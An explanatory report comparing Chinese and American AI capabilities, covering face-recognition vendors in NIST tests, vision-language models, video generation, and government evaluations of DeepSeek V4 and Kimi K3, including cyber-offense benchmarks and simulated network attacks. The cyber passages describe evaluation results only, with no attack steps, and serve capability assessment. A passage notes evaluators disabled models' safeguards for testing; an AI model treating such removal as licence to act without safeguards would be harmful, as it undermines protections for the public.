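DeepSeek redesigned this part of the transformer for V4. An earlier ByteDance method, Hyper-Connections, keeps several running totals and lets the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports that unrestricted mixing makes training very unstable. A mixture that enlarged the signal by 5% per layer, for example, would enlarge it about 20-fold over 61 layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company requires the mixing weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1 in every row and column, so the model can average its running totals but can't amplify them.

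Residual connections are the clearest case of vision research reaching frontier systems. Bela cites an analysis by *Nature* that found the 2015 paper to be the most cited of the century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. Which country should get the credit is less clear, because the four authors were Chinese and worked in Beijing, but for an American company, which published the method at once for anyone to use. Kaiming He now works at MIT and part-time at Google DeepMind, according to his university web page, *Kaiming He 何恺明*. Two of the others, Sun Jian and Zhang Xiangyu, went to Megvii, one of the new Chinese face-recognition companies.

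### The face-recognition companies in NIST's tests

SenseTime, Megvii and YITU sold recognition software, and Hikvision sold surveillance cameras as well. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from a German institute that studies China, describes SenseTime and Megvii as household names. It also warns that China trailed in two fundamentals, AI chips and the basic software for building neural networks.

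The best evidence of these companies' skill comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' software on photographs the developers have never seen. In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In a one-to-many test, it searches a large collection of photographs for one person. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and accepts pairs above a threshold. NIST might set the threshold so that only one in a million pairs of different people passes, then count how many genuine matches the software misses.

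YITU came first in NIST's one-to-one face recognition ranking in mid-2018, with a state research institute in Shenzhen second and Megvii fifth (Biometric Update, *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*). In September 2019, YITU led on three sets of photographs and Hikvision on a fourth, called "Wild" (Biometric Update, *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*). Biometric Update counted seven Chinese entries in the top ten in August 2020 (*Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). SenseTime and another Chinese company, CloudWalk, led the one-to-many ranking in May 2022 (Biometric Update, *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*).

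The ranking of face recognition programs depends on how they are used. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested 127 programs on one-to-many searches, mainly of police mugshots. When the best candidate counted however low its score, as it would for a detective reviewing the results, Microsoft's program missed 0.45% of people in a collection of 12 million. When the threshold was set to allow a false match in only one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the collection, Microsoft's program missed 15.8%, YITU's 12.4% and the Shenzhen institute's 10.7%.

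In the same tests, at least 28 developers beat the best program of 2013, which shows how fast the underlying technique had spread. Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks, the standard design for recognising images at the time, and name residual networks among the advances. The leading Chinese developers were therefore applying a published technique very well, and many of their competitors had it too.

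By 2026 an entry could rank low and still be accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the program in 112th place on one set of border photographs missed 1.1% of genuine matches at a false-match rate of one in a million. CloudWalk was still among the most accurate in that update, alongside companies from several other countries. In August the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most of the one-to-many tests.

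Chinese companies are less prominent in these later reports, but this may partly reflect which companies enter NIST's tests. In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and Hikvision on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and a bill in Congress that year would have barred Chinese companies from the tests.

### What police demand and data contributed

The Chinese police bought a lot of face recognition, and their contracts gave companies access to surveillance video. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the value of the video from the value of the money and connections that also came with a contract. They compared companies that won police contracts in areas with many high-resolution cameras to companies that won them in areas with few. The first group released about two more commercial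 products over the next three years, and more software for the government.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police bought more face recognition and cameras after episodes of unrest. The systems also seemed to help control protest, as weather that usually encourages it led to less protest in areas that had already bought more of them. Police forces with more of the technology later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Two years after a first contract of this kind, a supplier had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and its chance of starting to export had tripled.

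Both studies measure innovation by counting entries in a government software register. A company that adapted one face-recognition program for shops and then for office doors could register two products without improving the program. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products were "micro-inventions". Patent counts also show a concentration on vision, but they have the same weakness. Rodriguez, Toney and Flagg (2020), in *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision*, found that vision made up 37% of Chinese AI patents and 23% of American ones between 2000 and 2019, and that 65 of China's top 100 patenting organisations in the field were universities.

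### Why these companies don't lead in general models

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with other templates. It is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for different people, so it learns to ignore lighting, expression and background. A general model needs those details to answer questions about what is happening in a picture. It also needs to connect pictures with words, and street video rarely comes with written descriptions.

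SenseTime had other strengths that should have been easier to transfer to language modelling: many researchers, its own data centres and long experience of training large networks. Its language models are therefore a fair test of how far a vision company's advantages carry over. It launched its first SenseNova models in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.

SenseTime has shifted its business from computer vision to generative AI. In the first half of 2025, its vision revenue fell 14.8% to 436 million yuan while its generative AI revenue rose 72.7% to 1.8 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Aug 29* (2025). A year later, generative AI brought in nearly 80% of sales and the company made its first profit since listing, according to The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing*. The profit owed a lot to SenseTime's shares in other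 AI companies, which rose in value after those companies went public. On SenseTime's adjusted measure, it still lost 385.9 million yuan.

SenseTime's technical results are mixed. A business update from SenseTime (2026), more recent than its *2026H1 results*, placed its SenseNova 6.8 Flash among the leading "Flash-class" models. These models are smaller and cheaper, so SenseTime is not claiming to have reached the frontier. Its boldest claim is that its image generator, U1 Pro, ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on the DesignArena leaderboard.

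SenseTime's background therefore seems to have helped it more with images than with language. But SenseTime is only one company, and the blacklist and years of losses may explain its results as much as the kind of research it did. Individual researchers have carried their skills over more successfully. Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime vice-president, founded MiniMax, and Zhang Xiangyu moved from Megvii to StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that builds general models.

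### How a language model reads a picture

In a general model, the vision component has to produce something that the language model can read. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models are a good example because the company has published several generations of them. Qwen2-VL, from 2024, handles a picture in four steps:

1. It cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square is a list of 588 numbers.
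2. A vision encoder, which is itself a transformer, compares the squares with one another, so that the description of each one reflects its surroundings.
3. A small network merges every four neighbouring squares and converts the result into the same format as a word token.
4. The language model reads these picture tokens along with the words of the question, then writes its answer.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is split into 256 squares, which become 64 tokens, plus two that mark where the picture starts and ends. Each token also carries its row and column and, in a video, its time.

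The first Qwen-VL, from 2023, resized every picture to 448 by 448 pixels and turned it into 256 tokens, which made small print hard to read. Qwen2-VL kept pictures close to their original size. A scanned page of 1,092 by 1,540 pixels becomes 2,145 tokens, more than eight times as many, so the model can make out the words but has more to process. Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, reduced the processing by having most layers of its image encoder compare only nearby patches of the picture. Later that year, Qwen3-VL began passing information from several encoder layers to the language model, because the last layer's output can lack fine detail.

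Much of this builds on American work. In 2020, Google researchers popularised cutting pictures into squares for a transformer to process. Alibaba built the first Qwen-VL from an open copy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and Qwen3-VL's encoder from Google's SigLIP 2. Alibaba's own contribution was mostly in handling pictures of any size, long videos and documents in many languages.

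Alibaba then turned to models that act on what they see. In February 2026 it announced Qwen3.5, promising "native multimodal agents" in the announcement's title. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a test of how well models reason about physical space, cites the announcement.

### Reading documents

Wang Lingyi compared Chinese and American models at length in *别再问追没追上* (2026), published in June by Huxiu, a Chinese technology site. Wang judged that Chinese models were close to American ones in reading documents and generating short videos, but unreliable at operating a computer screen. The review gives users' experience more weight than test scores, so the scores are a useful check on its conclusions.

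Its evidence on documents includes a trial that a Reddit user ran on 1,000 documents. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL extracted the right information about 75% of the time, close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was two years old by June 2026, so matching it is weak evidence of being near the frontier. Newer results support Wang's conclusion better. The table shows some of the scores Moonshot published with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026.

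| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (converting document pages) | 88.8 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects, with pictures) | 78.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| MathVision (mathematics, with diagrams) | 84.2 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 86.1 |

Kimi's lead on documents is too small to mean much. OmniDocBench also comes from a Chinese laboratory and includes many Chinese pages, which may favour Chinese models. Older tests, such as DocVQA, which consists of questions about scanned documents, are too easy to separate the best systems. In early 2025, Alibaba reported a DocVQA score of 96.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, against 95.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

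### Visual reasoning

MMMU-Pro is a harder test of reasoning because its designers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the picture and raised the number of answer choices from four to up to ten. In autumn 2025 Qwen3-VL scored 69.3% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.4%. By January Kimi K2.5 was 2.5 points behind the best American model in Moonshot's table. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest scores in that table on both reasoning tests, although it was one of the best models for coding at the time, so a small lead or deficit on such tests is a poor guide to a model's overall standing.

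Models' scores also vary widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. *Vision2Code* (2026) tests how well models write code that recreates a picture, with another model grading the result. In one set of grades, Kimi K2.5 averaged 2.91, with 4.23 on one group of charts but 1.62 in chemistry and 1.18 on spatial pictures. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.62 and scored almost nothing in chemistry (0.11). The grader was Kimi K2.6, a later version of K2.5, so it may have scored K2.5 too highly.

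### Operating a computer screen

To operate a screen, a model receives a screenshot, chooses an action, and outputs where to click or what to type. It then gets a new screenshot and repeats the process. It can fail by misreading the screen, clicking a few pixels off target, or losing track of what it has already done. Wang describes Chinese models getting stuck in loops and misjudging positions.

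The usual test is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) says that a separate program checks the outcome of each task and that the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, drew on more than 300 pieces of feedback. People complete about 72% of the original tasks.

Chinese models were far behind on this test in 2025. Early that year, Alibaba reported 8.8% for its Qwen2.5-VL and 14.9% for Anthropic's Claude. In the autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% and Qwen3-VL scored 38.1%. The gap had nearly closed by January 2026, when Moonshot reported 63.3% for Kimi K2.5, against 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

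These scores don't fit well with the clear weakness Wang described five months later. Some of the complaints may concern older or smaller models, since many of the users Wang quotes run compressed models on their own computers. The test also leaves out much of what users care about. Most of its tasks are short, and Epoch AI found that about 15% need only a text terminal and another 30% let scripts replace much of the clicking. About a tenth of the tasks contained serious errors.

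Results also depend on the software around the model. The OpenForgeRL researchers tested their own agents with a program built for Kimi and added tools for running commands and editing files directly, without opening a desktop application. A model with such tools can score well even if it uses a mouse poorly. Wang is probably right that Chinese models were less dependable in long sessions, but the difference in basic ability looks smaller than the review suggests.

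Chinese developers are working hard on models that control screens. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one specialised model, cites several other recent Chinese systems, including Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo.

### Generating video

The leading Chinese video generators are Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou, and ByteDance's Seedance. Most such systems start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description or a starting picture. They work on the whole clip at once, which helps keep a face or a room the same from one frame to the next.

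No program can check whether a clip is good, so the main rankings rely on votes. Artificial Analysis shows people two clips made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and turns their choices into ratings like those in chess. A lead of 50 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time. In June 2025, Seedance 1.0 took first place for clips made from text and for those made from a picture, ahead of Google's Veo 3. The American company Runway took the lead for clips made from text that December with Gen-4.5.

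This supports Wang's view that Chinese companies are closer to the Americans in video than in language models. If anything, the review was slightly too cautious. It compared Kling and Seedance with Veo 3 and Runway's Gen-4, both already a year old, and described the Chinese systems as behind in generating sound. Kling and Seedance had both gained that feature in December 2025, though it may not work as well as Google's.

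People voting on short clips mainly favour those that look good and follow the prompt. Their votes are a weak test of whether a system can keep a story consistent over ten minutes, and an even weaker test of whether it understands the physical events it depicts.

### Which of these abilities a frontier system needs

A frontier system has to read documents, because much office work involves PDFs, scans and charts. It also needs enough visual reasoning to interpret charts and check its own work. Chinese models are close to the frontier in both abilities.

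An agent that can use a program through code is usually faster and makes fewer mistakes than one that has to click through menus. But a lot of business software can't be used through code, so an agent needs screen control to work with it. Better Chinese results in screen control would change an assessor's view more than better results in any of the other three abilities, provided the tests covered long sessions and were independent of the developers.

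Of these computer vision abilities, video generation is the least necessary for the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic reached the frontier without selling a video generator, and DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics although it couldn't process images. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video app. A Chinese lead in video generation is commercially valuable but isn't evidence of a lead in general AI, unless learning from video makes models more capable at other things.

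### Is video a route to more general AI?

Some researchers think computer vision will matter to the most advanced AI systems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at about 2 megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. The largest language models of early 2024 had trained on roughly a fifth as many bytes of text.

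Volume alone is no longer a strong argument for training on video. At about four bytes per token, the text that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash comes to 1.6 × 10^14 bytes, which is more than the child's total. Video is also very repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to reason perfectly well. The stronger argument is that text leaves out things a robot needs to know, because people rarely write down how a shirt folds or how a full cup behaves when someone carries it.

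The experimental evidence that video models can reason is mixed. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as drawing a path through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. That is a large improvement, but a system that needs ten attempts is not yet a dependable reasoner.

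Kang and colleagues (2024), many of them at ByteDance, reported a less hopeful result in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video models on simple simulated objects that obeyed known physical laws. The models predicted motion well in situations like those in training but badly in others, and making the models larger didn't fix this. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball tended to turn it into a blue square, because it matched the ball to the nearest example by colour and had not learned that objects keep their shape.

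The opposing view is that language, code and RL matter more. Code and mathematics suit RL because the answers are easy to check, and better code also speeds up AI research. Video has no such check, and a robot learns slowly because it has to act in real time and sometimes breaks things. The record so far supports this view, since the gains that made models useful for long tasks came mainly from text and code. When OpenAI closed Sora, it kept researchers working on simulating the world for robotics, so it did not completely abandon the other route.

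China would be well placed if the video route succeeded. Kuaishou and ByteDance run enormous short-video platforms, whose clips cover far more of life than police footage does and often come with speech and captions. SenseTime already lists spatial intelligence and physical world models among its 2026 releases. A good sign that this advantage mattered for frontier systems would be a model trained with video that did better at planning or science than one trained with the same computing power but no video.

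## Government tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Many of the published scores for Chinese models come from their developers, who choose which tests to report. The US and British governments now run their own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and is part of NIST, which also tests face recognition. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so both bodies can test them without the developer's help.

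### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick them to suit the results. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases are used to measure how much of the new version works.

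CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. On tasks that required an agent, every model ran in the same simple agent program with the same token budget.

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
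| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
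| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All domains | Overall score, in points | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It scored 44% on PortBench, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%, and the gap on ARC-AGI-2 was almost as wide.

V4 seems to be weaker at unfamiliar puzzles and at long tasks with tools, whether or not DeepSeek could have seen the questions. The widest gap in the table, 39 points, is on a public test, the 285 cybersecurity challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of the tasks. The mathematics tests leave little room for a gap because they consist of advanced high school problems, and today's leading models solve nearly all of them.

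Earlier evaluations found the same weakness. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the model scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, against 91.8% for GPT-5, but solved only 40.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, against 73.5% for GPT-5. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, similarly judged Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

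### DeepSeek's account of its own position

On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

In writing, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind in reasoning, a longer lag than the two months its choice of benchmarks implied. The upper end of that estimate is two months short of CAISI's figure.

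### How CAISI turns scores into months

To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question:

$$p=\sigma(\theta-\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty and *p* is the chance that the model solves the task. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are older tests that allow V4 to be compared with earlier models.

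CAISI then expresses ability in points. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For GPT-5.5 and V4, the calculation is:

$$10^{(1260-800)/400}=10^{1.15}\approx 14$$

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

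Because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which hides part of the difference, a factor of 14 can correspond to scores as close as 44% and 78%. The next table applies the formula to an imaginary test with three tasks.

| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |
| Average | 50% | 79% |

The averages are close to the real results on the two held-out tests. On the easy task, as on the mathematics benchmarks, even a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores.

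To calculate the lag in months, CAISI plots the scores of each country's leading models by release date. It fits one straight line to the American scores and another to the Chinese ones, and the lines are about eight months apart. Matching V4 to GPT-5 alone gives nearly the same lag, since GPT-5 came out eight and a half months earlier.

The method gives each model a single number for ability, so the result depends on which domains CAISI includes. CAISI weights the five domains equally, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. V4 would have done better if each test had counted equally.

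CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. This is two months shorter than V4's lag, but some of the apparent gain may come from a change in the tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 on PortBench (41.7% against 43.8%, with overlapping margins of error).

### Kimi K3 and Moonshot's choice of tests

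Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Two of the three American models had been out for less than six weeks, and the third for seven.

The list covered abilities unevenly. Twelve benchmarks tested vision and another twelve tested agents, but none tested cybersecurity or very long texts, and the list included little advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

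K3's results in coding were more impressive. It tied with Fable 5 for the top score on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast low-level code for AI chips. Such code makes experiments cheaper, so this ability could help Moonshot build its next model.

Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, as Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for well-known benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks, but he presents this as an impression and gives no measurements. He is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes directly with Moonshot.

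### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

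| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32% without achieving full code execution, the most serious outcome, on any task. All 41 tasks concern one piece of browser software. The institutes' estimate of K3's general cyber ability rests on this benchmark alone and has a wide margin of error. Small differences in ExploitBench scores mean little. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% only two weeks earlier.

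The simulated network has about 20 computers, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. K3 averaged 17 steps but completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts, so it can do the whole task, though not yet reliably. The two best American models completed all 32 steps in six and seven of ten attempts.

The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. To compare the models' full abilities, the institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the versions available to the public.

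Moonshot later released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder links K3's weak cyber results to distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which is the subject of a separate dispute.

### Do Chinese models do better on public tests?

A model overfits to a benchmark when its score overstates how well it handles new questions of the same kind. This can happen by accident, if the training data includes test questions, or because the developer trains the model heavily on similar questions.

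*How far behind are open models?* looked for signs of this in nine public and eight private benchmarks. For a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model passing and the first open model passing. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models hardly changed the recent results.

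Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would some flaws in the data.

- Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.
- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of its problems.
- During testing, the ARC puzzles pass through closed developers' own servers, so those developers could in theory have collected them.

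All three would exaggerate the lag on private tests. Several of the public benchmarks, meanwhile, rely on scores that developers reported themselves. Overfitting therefore probably has a smaller effect than the near-doubling of the lag suggests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem in its evaluation of V4 by running the model itself, and it still found large gaps on both held-out tests.

Another check uses the AIME mathematics competition, which sets new questions every year. The 2025 questions appeared that February, after some models had finished training. According to Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while twelve Western models scored an average of 10% lower. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the questions had not become harder.

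This evidence is weak. If the two groups handled new questions equally well, a difference this large would still appear about 9% of the time by chance (*p* = 0.09), and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Scores from two other testing groups showed smaller differences (19.4% against 15.6%, and 11.2% against 10.8%). Individual models also varied far more than the averages did. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models lost only 2% of its score, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 60%. At most, the comparison suggests that some Chinese models from 2025 did worse on new problems, and it can't show why.

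### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, also uses a form of item response theory. It works with a model's overall score on each benchmark, and it gives a benchmark two properties instead of one:

$$s=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big)$$

The expected score *s* depends on the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*. The slope *α* describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. The index can compare models over several years because it works even when some models haven't been run on every test.

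On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers a shorter period and leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's largest.

The estimated lag also depends on the rule used to measure it. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026. The best American score had been about 150 since GPT-5 in August 2025, and it rose to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro that November. K2.6's score falls between those two, which puts it between five and eight months behind. The margin of error for K2.6's score, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, although much of that uncertainty probably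 applies to all recent models alike.

scaling01 shows how much the answer depends on the index. On a preliminary calculation of K3's ECI, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it was announced. On Artificial Analysis' index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of the second index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are areas where K3 is strong.

These backward-looking figures all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking figure estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 calculated that if the trends of July 2026 continued, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The forward-looking lag is longer because the American trend is steeper, but as a forecast it is much less certain.

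UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cybersecurity, puts open models four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. They did worse in the 32-step network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model in cybersecurity. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

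Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to China Daily. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its earlier figures as 9% in May and 6% in June.

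The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts, so a 3% gap isn't necessarily small. In CAISI's results, V4's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 4%, though each model would be just as likely to solve each task as before. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 is only 5% below GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

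Percentages also vary between rankings. On Artificial Analysis' index, even Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about a fifth below the leaders, and V4.1-Flash, the model on which Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure is based, scores much lower still.

| Source | What it compares | Lag or gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four domains, June 2026 | about 6 months |
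| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, reasoning, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
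| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | Best model from each country, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Leading Chinese and American models, after September 2026 | about 3% |

Most estimates of the lag in months fall between four and eight. The larger estimates tend to come from tests that use private questions or long tasks. These tests deserve more weight than short public ones because they are closer to the work people want from a frontier system.

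Sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025, so its newer figure is an improvement, at least in cybersecurity. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China's lag had fallen from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months. None of the tests that measure the lag in months supports so low a figure across all abilities. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

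### Objections to CAISI's tests

Nobody outside CAISI can fully check its PortBench results, because CAISI has kept the questions private and, when it reported on V4, had not yet published a detailed description of the test. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but it also hides any mistakes in them. Even without PortBench, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation designed, and by 39 points on the public cybersecurity test.

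A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower than the ARC team's own figures. CAISI explains that it averages the tasks differently. The gap is about the same for both models, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

A more political objection is that CAISI has an interest in the result, and so has reasons to choose tests on which American models do well. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and part of its job is to help secure American leadership in AI. According to NIST, when CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

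CAISI committed to the tests in advance, published its formula and margins of error, and checked its set-up against the developers' own results. When it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

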